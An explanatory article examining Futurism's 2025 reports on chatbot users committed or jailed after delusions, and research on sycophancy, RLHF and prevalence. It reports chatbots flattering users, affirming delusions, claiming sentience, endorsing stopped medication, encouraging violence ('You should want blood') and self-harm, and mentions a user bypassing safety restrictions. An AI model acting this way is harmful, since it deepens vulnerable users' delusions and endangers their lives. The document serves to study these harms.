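# Futurism's June 2025 reporting on chatbot users who were committed or jailed after delusions

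## What did Futurism report in June 2025, and who was committed or jailed?

In June 2025 the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré published two articles in Futurism, a technology news site, about people who had lost touch with reality while using chatbots. *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), published on 10 June, gathered accounts from families and friends. *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), published on 28 June, reported that some of these users had been jailed or committed to psychiatric hospitals against their will. The phrase "ChatGPT psychosis" was already in use online. It is a variant of a broader popular label, "AI psychosis", and neither term is a diagnosis.

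ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot. It produces plausible replies to users' messages using a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a huge amount of text. During most of the cases reported in 2025, the default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Chatbots of this kind tend to agree with and flatter the user even when the user is wrong, which is called sycophancy.

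Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. It occurs in several illnesses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Most of the delusions in these two articles are grandiose (the person believes they have a mission to save the world) or persecutory (the person believes someone wants to harm them), and some are both. A few of the people also sound manic. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy, little sleep and inflated confidence, sometimes with delusions.

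Involuntary commitment means admission to psychiatric care under legal authority, without the patient's consent. Each U.S. state writes its own rules, but the process is much the same everywhere. It starts with an emergency hold, during which a physician or another qualified professional evaluates the person. *Legal Tools Throughout the Behavioral Health Care Continuum* (2026), a paper for SAMHSA, the federal mental health and addiction agency, gives the typical length as two to five days. A judge does not normally review the hold while it lasts. When it ends, the hospital must release the patient, admit them voluntarily or ask a court for a commitment order. Since 1979 the Supreme Court has required "clear and convincing evidence" for such an order. The usual grounds are danger to oneself, danger to others, or grave disability (an inability to look after oneself). Strange beliefs alone do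 not normally meet that standard.

Voluntary patients agree to be admitted, but their stay can resemble commitment because psychiatric wards are usually locked and patients often cannot leave on request. According to a 2014 study that SAMHSA cites, most jurisdictions have a waiting period, often 72 hours, after a voluntary patient asks to leave, and the hospital can seek commitment at the end of it.

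### The families' accounts

Five weeks before Harrison Dupré's report, Miles Klee (2025) covered the same subject in Rolling Stone. *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* followed up a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", which a 27-year-old teacher had started. Her partner had begun by using ChatGPT to organise his day, and within four or five weeks he believed that the chatbot was God, and then that he himself was. Others told similar stories. A mechanic in Idaho, who had used the chatbot for troubleshooting and for translating Spanish, now believed he had brought it to life, and it had given him the title "spark bearer". Klee's sources were mostly partners and ex-partners, and they described relationships ending. None of them reported that anyone had been committed or arrested.

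Futurism had already covered Klee's story once, in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, with a small error. Tangermann attributed the teacher's words about her partner, who cried as he read ChatGPT's messages aloud, to a 41-year-old mother whose ex-husband had a theory about soap on food, and so treated the two men as one. The error isn't Harrison Dupré's, but it shows how easily anonymous anecdotes get mixed up when they are retold.

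Her own first article also relied on people close to the users, and the losses they described were heavier. A mother of two said her former husband called ChatGPT "Mama", proclaimed himself the messiah of a new AI religion and wore tattoos of AI-generated spiritual symbols. Another woman's husband wanted help with a screenplay, but within weeks he believed that he and the chatbot had to save the planet from climate disaster. One man became homeless and cut off everyone who tried to help him, while ChatGPT gave him conspiracy theories about spy groups and human trafficking and called him "The Flamekeeper". A counselling centre dismissed a therapist as she broke down, and an attorney's practice fell apart. A man with a history of depression and substance dependence quit his job to open a "hypnotherapy school", stayed up all night and forgot to eat.

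Some relatives gave Futurism screenshots, which are the strongest material in the article. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a man that it had found evidence of the FBI targeting him and that he could access redacted CIA files with his mind. It compared him to Jesus and Adam, told him "You are not crazy," and steered him away from mental health support.

Two psychiatrists looked at this material for Futurism. Nina Vasan of Stanford University called the replies "incredibly sycophantic" and thought they were making the delusions worse. Ragy Girgis, a psychosis specialist at Columbia University, said, "You do not feed into their ideas. That is wrong." Both had good grounds for their criticism, since a psychiatrist can tell from a transcript whether a clinician would give that reply to a psychotic person. A few screenshots are much less reliable evidence of when the person fell ill or what the illness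 was.

Harrison Dupré asked which way the causation ran and answered "likely somewhere in between". One woman, whose relationship had ended in her partner's breakdown, thought ChatGPT was not the only factor but had sped things up and made them worse. Another was certain that her loved one would never have reached this point without it.

The first article reports no commitments or jailings, but it describes a woman with schizophrenia, stable on medication for years, who had begun using ChatGPT heavily. She said it had told her she was not schizophrenic, and she stopped taking her medication. Her sister was bracing for a psychotic episode, because the family could not "force her into proper care" until she had one.

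### The four people in the second article

The second article follows four people closely. All of them are anonymous.

The first is a man whose wife told Futurism his story. She said he had no history of mania, delusion or psychosis. About twelve weeks before she spoke to Futirism, he had turned to ChatGPT for help with a permaculture and construction project, and the conversations drifted into philosophy. He came to believe that he had brought forth a sentient AI, that together they had "broken" mathematics and physics, and that he had to save the world. He stopped sleeping, lost weight quickly and was let go from his job. He kept urging his wife to talk to ChatGPT herself so that she would understand, but she saw flattery in its messages. Eventually she and a friend decided to take him to hospital and went out to buy petrol for the drive. They came back to find him in what appears to have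 been a suicide attempt. The friend called emergency services, an ambulance crew took him to the emergency room, and he was then involuntarily committed to a psychiatric facility.

On those facts, the legal ground for committing him is clear enough, since he was a danger to himself. The article doesn't mention a hearing or how long he stayed, so "involuntarily committed" could mean an emergency hold of a few days or a judge's order for something longer.

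The second man, who gave his own account, was in his early 40s and also had no history of mental illness. He had just started a stressful new job and wanted ChatGPT to speed up some administrative work. Over ten days he became convinced that the world was under threat, that his wife and children might die and that he had to prevent it. He remembered crawling across the floor to his wife, begging her to listen. She called 911, and when the police arrived he was in the back garden, trying to talk to an officer "backwards through time". Then, he said, he had a moment of clarity. He thanked his wife, told her he needed a doctor and admitted himself, staying for several days.

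So his admission was voluntary, but police and an ambulance were already at the house. If he had refused to go, the responders might well have taken him in on an emergency hold. His legal status depended on a few lucid minutes, and he may have been about as ill as the first man.

The third person is a woman in her late 30s who had managed bipolar disorder with medication for years. She began using ChatGPT to help write an e-book. She had never been especially religious, but she was soon telling friends that she was a prophet who could channel messages from another dimension and heal people by touch. She stopped her medication, closed her business and cut off anyone who disagreed with her or with ChatGPT. A close friend gave this account. People around her said she was still extremely manic when the article was published. The article does not report that she was committed or arrested.

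The fourth is a man in his early 30s with schizophrenia, which he too had managed with medication for years. He used Microsoft's Copilot, which Futurism described as using the same OpenAI technology as ChatGPT. He developed a romantic relationship with it, stopped his medication and stayed up late. In extensive chat logs, he wrote that he did not want to sleep and had decided not to take his medication, alongside delusional passages. Copilot's replies professed love for him, agreed to the late nights and affirmed the delusions. Police arrested him for a non-violent offence in early June, when his friends say he was clearly in psychosis. He spent a few weeks in jail and then went to a mental health facility. The article came out that same month, so the case was still unfolding as Harrison Dupré wrote it. She does not give the offence or the legal basis for his entering the facility.

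Both people with earlier diagnoses had stopped taking their medication, which can cause a relapse even without a chatbot. In the Copilot case, the logs show that Copilot went along with the decision to stop. For the woman with bipolar disorder, the article does not report that ChatGPT had any part in that decision.

### The man in Florida

The second article also mentions a death, citing the New York Times and Rolling Stone. Police in Florida shot and killed a man after what Harrison Dupré called "an intense relationship with ChatGPT". When he told the chatbot his violent fantasies about OpenAI's executives, it replied, "You should want blood."

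Alex Taylor, aged 35, is the only one of the five who is named. His father, Kent, has spoken on the record, including to a local television station for WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father has AI warning after son's deadly encounter*. He has notebooks filled with hundreds of the messages between his son and the chatbot. According to another Futurism writer, Al-Sibai, in *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*, Taylor had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia and had previously used ChatGPT without trouble. He then began a dystopian novel about AI, gave it up and taught himself how to get round chatbots' safety restrictions. He fell in love with a ChatGPT persona named Juliet and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. He had also stopped taking his medication without his father's knowledge. After the two fought, his father called the police and warned them that his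 son was mentally ill. Taylor charged at the officers with a knife and they shot him. His last messages show that he meant to die.

Harrison Dupré's article leaves out the diagnoses, the medication and the bypassed safeguards. She opens the next section by saying it is alarming that people with no history of mental health issues are falling into crisis. A reader could easily mistake Taylor for one of them.

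### The headline and the cases

The headline overstates the cases in the article. Of the four people the article follows, one was involuntarily committed after using ChatGPT. The only person jailed had been using Copilot, not ChatGPT. The man who had a ten-day breakdown admitted himself for psychiatric care, and the woman with bipolar disorder was neither hospitalized nor jailed.

Harrison Dupré wrote that she had heard "numerous" accounts of commitment or jail, and she may well have had cases that she could not print in detail. Near the end she quotes "one of the women whose husband was involuntarily committed", which implies at least two such husbands. But this woman remembers her husband as always soft-spoken, and the permaculture man had a "gentle personality", so she may be that man's wife. If Copilot ran on the same underlying technology as ChatGPT, the brand matters little when asking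 what such conversations do to people. It does matter a good deal in deciding which company should answer for them, and there the headline names the wrong product.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, repeats the looser version. Its entry *Incident 1106* lists "several involuntary psychiatric commitments" among the cases, and describes them as reported and alleged. The entry is a collection of news coverage, and three of its four reports are Futurism's own, so it cannot serve as independent confirmation of them.

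### What this kind of reporting can establish

Most of the evidence is second-hand. In the second article, only the man with the ten-day breakdown described his own illness, and he does not remember much of it. A wife or a friend supplied the rest. A wife would know whether her husband lost his job, stopped sleeping and went to hospital in an ambulance, and the people in both articles had no obvious reason to invent such events. OpenAI and Microsoft sent Futurism general statements, and neither disputed any particular case. But the second article cites no hospital, police or court records for the four, and because they are anonymous, nobody else can look for any.

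The chat logs are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory, but they support a narrower claim. They show that ChatGPT and Copilot affirmed delusions in messages to people who by then were writing delusional things. A Stanford study of therapy chatbots, which Harrison Dupré also cites, found the same behaviour in tests. But relatives chose which screenshots to send, and presumably they sent the worst. Without the whole conversation, it is hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot first brought up the FBI or the messiah.

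Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who specialises in psychosis, reviewed details of the cases and conversations between some of the people and ChatGPT. He agreed that the people appeared to have a form of delusional psychosis, including those with no history of serious mental illness. "I think it is an accurate term," he told Futurism, adding that he would emphasise "the delusional part". He had also seen similar cases in his own practice, which may be his most valuable contribution because he had met those patients. He had not examined the people in the article, so although his opinion was informed, he could not distinguish a first manic episode from schizophrenia, or either from the effects of a drug or a physical illness. His agreement that they appeared delusional also does not establish that a chatbot caused their delusions.

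"No prior history" is the detail that has impressed readers most, and it is among the hardest to check. It means that nobody had diagnosed a mental illness and the family had not noticed one. A commenter under Slashdot's *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'* pointed out that both men could already have had an undetected illness. Psychosis also has to begin at some point in everyone who develops it, and a person in the early stages of mania might well start talking to a chatbot all night. In the wife's account, ChatGPT use came before the delusions. That order fits the idea that the chatbot set them off, but it fits nearly as well with an illness that had already begun.

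The articles provide no usable evidence of how common these cases are. The first calls the phenomenon "extremely widespread" on the basis of social media posts and a steady stream of messages. Both articles, and Tangermann's before them, ask readers to write in if a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Such appeals help reporters find cases but can't show how common they are, because people whose relatives use ChatGPT without trouble don't write in. Hundreds of millions of people were using it by August 2025, when The Philadelphia Inquirer published *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* The mental health experts in that piece considered the stories anecdotal but troubling enough to deserve proper study, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

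## How can a chatbot strengthen a delusion?

The usual explanation starts with how companies train chatbots. Once a language model has learned to predict text, people repeatedly choose which of two replies they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices and gives each new reply a score, called a reward. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. Developers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

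People like it when others agree with them. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how the raters' bias gets into the reward used to train the chatbot. Roughly, if agreeable replies get more reward on average than other replies, training will make the chatbot agree more often, even if no developer intends it.

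*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes how a conversation might strengthen a delusion. It has no new data, but its account fits many of the stories in Futurism. In this account, a person starts with an ordinary task, finds the chatbot useful and comes to trust it. The talk turns personal or philosophical, and the person tries out an odd idea. The chatbot agrees, fluently and confidently, and adds detail, some of it invented. The person comes back more certain and puts the idea more strongly, and the chatbot builds on that. A friend would probably object at some point, but someone who talks to a chatbot all night sees less of their friends. Lack of sleep also makes it easier to lose touch with reality.

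Long conversations can strengthen a delusion because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window, and tends to continue in the same vein. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that this limit has grown. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so an odd exchange soon fell outside that limit. GPT-4o's window was about thirty times as large.

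Some chatbots also store details about the user and bring them into later chats, so starting a new conversation doesn't remove their influence. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared such memory systems with models that were given the earlier chat itself, and the memory systems more often gave up correct answers to agree with the user. The step that selects what to store caused much of the increase, perhaps because it keeps a user's opinion and drops the doubts around it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored profiles made some models more agreeable but not Llama 4 Scout, possibly just because it was bad at building profiles.

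### A model of a perfectly rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only gullible people are vulnerable to delusions strengthened by a chatbot. An ideal Bayesian always changes their beliefs by exactly the amount that the rules of probability require.

The model has one question with two possible answers, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulated world they are safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round goes like this:

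1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts.
3. It reports one fact. Some of the time (a share π of its replies) it is sycophantic, and picks whatever claim will best support the opinion she just voiced, even a false one. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully.
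4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The chatbot has no goal of persuading her that vaccines are dangerous. It only ever backs up her latest message.

Chandra and colleagues assume that each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5. The following example uses those probabilities but isn't from their paper. Suppose a user trusts the chatbot to be impartial and starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous. She thinks a reply pointing to danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5. The first raises her confidence to 60%, the second to 69% and the third to 77%. Once replies pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by twelve, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which is false.

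Whether she gets there depends on how often the replies point the wrong way. For an impartial chatbot that is always 40% of the time, so she will nearly always learn the truth in the end. For a sycophantic one it depends on what she already believes:

| Her belief in the falsehood | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic half the time, may invent facts | Always sycophantic, true facts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
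| 10% | 40% | 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| 70% | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% | 59% |

(The last three columns give the chance that the next reply supports the falsehood.)

With the half-sycophantic chatbot, the tipping point is 60%. Most replies push her back towards the truth below that point but further away above it, where each push makes the next one more likely.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with a fully sycophantic one. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate measurably. A chatbot that made up claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also misled simulated users, but less often, so agreeing with the user does harm beyond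 that of fabrication.

Then they limited the chatbot to true statements. Spirals became rarer but did not go away, and 10% sycophancy still raised the rate. The last column of the table shows why. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can usually find a true fact that supports her view, such as a child's real allergic reaction. In the illustration, the tipping point moves up to about 71%. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from making things up and still leave this problem in place.

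Warning the user helped more. Chandra and colleagues fully informed her of the chatbot's strategy and let her work out how sycophantic it was as they talked. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became so obvious that she discounted it.

The word "ideal" in the title needs some care, though, because the first user reasons flawlessly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The warned user is the fairer test, and her extra risk is small, as it must be if she updates her beliefs correctly. She can then become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible.

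The model also assumes that the user never talks to anyone else or reads a newspaper. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds outside evidence to a related model and finds that strong enough evidence can reverse a false belief. Clinical delusions, however, persist despite evidence that would always change a Bayesian reasoner's mind. The model therefore shows that agreement can mislead a careful reasoner, but a person can be 99% sure of a false claim about vaccines without being psychotic.

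### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on real conversations. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user endorses a delusion" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled every message. Its labels matched the human majority in 77.9% of the 560 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

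More than 80% of the chatbots' messages carried at least one marker of sycophancy. (A chart in the same paper puts it at more than 70%, apparently because it averages across participants.) That figure sounds worse than it is, because one of the markers is restating what the user has just said, which any polite assistant does. It is more telling that the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

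The replies to people in crisis are the most disturbing part. Two researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. It is unclear how often they encouraged it, because the paper gives both a third and 17%. After suicidal messages, they discouraged self-harm or pointed users to help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. These samples are small and come from only a few people.

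Moore and colleagues studied people who came forward because they felt harmed, many through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Some participants had already told their stories to the press, so the logs are not fully independent of the journalism. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that people who chat with GPT-4o for months and stay well receive just as much flattery.

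Affection seems to matter as well as agreement. In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticises sycophancy-based accounts for focusing on beliefs. These findings give that criticism some support, as does the case in Futurism's report of a man who fell in love with Copilot.

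In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same set of messages to test whether delusional messages from the user or the chatbot predicted later ones from the other, beyond what each side's own history predicted. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or so, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer.

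The largest influence was the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional too. This is more than simple flattery, because once a chatbot has said that the user is a prophet, it tends to keep to the story even when the user has stopped pushing it. But the method only establishes the order of events, and a user whose illness was getting worse for other reasons could produce some of the same pattern.

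### How chatbots do in tests

Tests avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give different chatbots the same message. An early example is the Stanford study that Harrison Dupré cited in June 2025. Researchers compared chatbots' replies with good practice in therapy, and found that the chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models of that time.

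Shen, Hamati and colleagues reported a more systematic test in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, 2026). They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, and matched each with a similar message without psychotic content. In August 2025 they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT: the free one, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 Auto. Clinicians who did not know which version had produced a reply rated it as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate.

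All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages than on the matched ones. In separate analyses, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high with the free version, 14 times with GPT-4o and 9 times with GPT-5 Auto. A joint analysis gave 26 times for the free version and 8.5 times for GPT-5 Auto. In *From the Editor*, Gratzer quotes one exchange in which a user says a "cosmic council" has appointed them to guide humanity and asks what to prioritise. ChatGPT called this "an incredible—and profound—calling" and supplied a list.

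Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, misreads these ratios by treating odds as probabilities. If, for illustration, 5% of replies to ordinary messages were inappropriate, odds 26 times as high would mean that about 58% of replies to psychotic messages were, which is about 12 times the rate for ordinary messages. That would still be terrible. Amandeep Jutla, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that it found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. He also thought that testing single messages might understate the problem, because the reported conversations were so long.

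*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from real chats, mostly about 20 messages long, by 18 users who had experienced delusions. At each user message, a newer model was given the conversation up to that point, and another model, GPT-5.1, judged its reply.

GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 15.6% of its replies. The figure in the original conversations was 86.2%, but the researchers had picked those passages for their bad replies. GPT-4o scored 50.3% when they reran it on the same passages, which is a fairer baseline and still shows a large improvement in OpenAI's models. Other companies' results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and a version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Larger and newer models were not reliably better.

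Longer conversations made things worse here too. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Nicholls and colleagues got more hopeful results when they gave five models the same invented conversation with a delusional user, cut to 0, 50 or 116 turns. GPT-4o's risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 to 2.12 as the conversation grew, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became more protective. The invented user was by then claiming to be able to edit reality, which may be easier to recognise as illness than the muddled messages in a real chat log. Still, the result shows that a long conversation doesn't necessarily weaken a chatbot's safeguards.

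Both tests used the interface for software developers rather than the app that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the same 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the developer interface as in the app, while GPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. DelusionEval also left out memory between chats. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating what any user would see.

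### Why so few people?

One objection is that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that flatter them, and nearly all of them stay sane. If agreement were enough to cause a delusion, we would expect far more cases.

Part of the answer is how much some people use chatbots. Some users in Moore and colleagues' logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot in a few months, far more than most people ever do. The Bayesian model suggests that a user's starting belief also matters. In the table above, the same half-sycophantic chatbot mostly corrects a user who gives the falsehood a 10% chance and mostly misleads one who gives it 70%. Someone who already half believes that the neighbours are spying on them starts past the tipping point, where the chatbot is more likely to mislead them, and someone with no one else to talk to gets less evidence against the belief.

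Clinicians attribute the rest to individual vulnerability. In the stress-vulnerability model, people differ in how prone they are to psychosis, and enough stress can trigger it in a susceptible person. Olisaeloka and colleagues list loneliness, existing mental illness and poor understanding of AI among the factors that might make someone more susceptible. They also describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had reassured her that she was not crazy, but she had also been losing sleep and taking prescription stimulants, so more than one of these factors probably contributed.

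Mild delusional ideas are fairly common in people who never become ill. Mehta and colleagues note that clinically significant delusions preoccupy a person more, are held more firmly and cause more distress. A chatbot that will discuss the idea at any hour, and always calls it fascinating, could plausibly increase both the preoccupation and the conviction.

Vulnerability answers the objection, but it also makes the chatbot's own contribution harder to isolate. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that the vulnerability comes first and leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes things worse. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found, in one set of American hospital records, that chatbot use that worsened psychosis was most common among patients in their first episode. One would expect this both if chatbots aggravate an illness that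 is just beginning and if the onset of the illness keeps people talking to them.

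## How often does this happen, and is the chatbot the cause?

The data closest to Futurism's subject come from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the group collected accounts through a form on its website, removed identifying details and passed the accounts to King's College London. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Pairs of clinicians rated the accounts, and a third rater settled disagreements.

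Thirty-nine accounts mention a hospital admission, 16 mention an involuntary one, and nine mention an arrest. Four people reported that the user had died by suicide. The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. So people besides Harrison Dupré's sources have described commitments and arrests, although some of those sources may also have filled in the form.

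As with Futurism's appeals to readers, only people with a story of harm had much reason to write in. Nobody knows how many chatbot users, harmed or not, the 185 represent, so the percentages can't be turned into a risk. For example, 39 out of 185 doesn't mean that about a fifth of people who get into trouble with a chatbot end up in hospital. The accounts were also short and unverified, and any hospital stay a writer left out went uncounted.

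Only half of the delusional users seem to have had a chatbot that agreed with them, which is surprisingly few given how much flattery Moore and colleagues found in chat logs. The same problem probably explains this, since many relatives had presumably never read the chats. Just three of the 185 accounts describe a chatbot challenging the user's beliefs.

Morrin and colleagues also suspected a new mental illness in 83 cases. This is one of the weakest numbers in the paper, so it offers only weak support for Futurism's stories about people with no psychiatric history. The raters agreed poorly on it (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), though they agreed well on involuntary admission (0.78). The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. The form for users did, and 52 of the 95 users reported one, though only eight reported a psychotic disorder.

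Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, so the update may have contributed. But the dates may also cluster there because the form went online that August, soon after a wave of press coverage, and people tend to report recent events. Morrin and another author have OpenAI funding for other research, and the head of the Human Line Project is also an author, so any biases might pull in opposite directions.

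### What hospital records add

To estimate a rate, researchers need a known number of people to divide by. Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had one for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026). Clinicians there had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients, from December 2022 to April 2026, for words such as "ChatGPT". Then they kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read their notes by hand.

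That left 73 people. In 28 of them, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, and the researchers called this group "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used a chatbot in a neutral way, for example to look up recipes. The other 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes did not show that they had used a chatbot. Dividing the 28 people in the "AI psychosis" group by all 215,712 patients gives 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700.

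Bergson and colleagues then sorted the 28 by the part the chatbot had played:

- **Catalyst** (3 patients): it set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy.
- **Amplifier** (18 patients, or 64%): it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas.
- **Object** (6 patients): the delusion was about the chatbot itself.
- **Co-author** (none): it developed a harmful story with the user over many exchanges.

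One patient fitted none of these. The raters classed nobody as a co-author case, which is odd given how much joint storytelling chat logs contain. But they had only psychiatrists' notes, which rarely record a conversation in enough detail to show what the patient and the chatbot each added.

Seventeen of the 28, or 61%, were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of those with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. For most of the 28, the chatbot amplified symptoms they already had. This was true of at least seven of the first-episode patients, which is possible because psychosis often builds up for weeks or months before anyone diagnoses it. Sixteen of the 28 had also been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of the first-episode patients must have had an earlier stay, presumably for something other than psychosis.

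Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, and a chatbot supplies answers. That is plausible. A more mundane possibility is that doctors take a much fuller history from new patients, so they would be more likely to hear about all-night conversations with ChatGPT. A long-standing patient at a routine appointment might mention only an everyday use, such as finding a recipe.

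The bigger limitation is that everyone in all three groups had a psychotic disorder. The comparison can show which psychotic patients had harmful interactions with chatbots, but not whether people who use chatbots become psychotic more often than people who don't. Although 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, far more people were using chatbots by then and more doctors knew to ask about them, so the timing is weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

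The figure of 1 in 7,700 is probably too low, because it leaves out every case that a clinician didn't ask about or write down. It also counts patients who came for anxiety, depression or anything else, so the rate among patients with psychosis must be higher. The paper doesn't give the number needed to calculate that rate.

A Danish study found a higher rate using a looser definition. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched psychiatric records in the same way for *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, so the rate is about 1 in 1,400. But the 38 include people with suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. PsyPost put the number with worsened delusions at 11, or about 1 in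 4,900, which is not far from the Vanderbilt figure. Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg". He is surely right that some cases are missing from the records, but nobody has measured how many.

### OpenAI's 0.07%

The most quoted estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) multiply this by ChatGPT's reported 800 million weekly users and get about 560,000 people.

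Bergson and colleagues write that their own estimate "converges" with OpenAI's. It doesn't. One is more than five times the other, and even a perfect match would have been a coincidence, because the two percentages measure different things:

| Source | What counts as a case | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morrin and colleagues | An account of a user with delusions | An unknown number of users | No rate possible |
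| Bergson and colleagues | A patient whose psychosis got worse with chatbot use, according to the notes | 215,712 mental health patients over about 40 months | 0.013% |
| OpenAI | A user whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | All users active in one week | 0.07% |

The Vanderbilt count included only patients whose notes linked a chatbot to a worsening illness, but OpenAI's count would include a man who had been manic for a month before he opened ChatGPT, even if it told him to see a doctor and he went.

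OpenAI's estimate is also uncertain. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its method to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For illustration, if the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, that would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people. It must also miss people, such as those who describe a delusion calmly or don't mention it that week. The company warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved.

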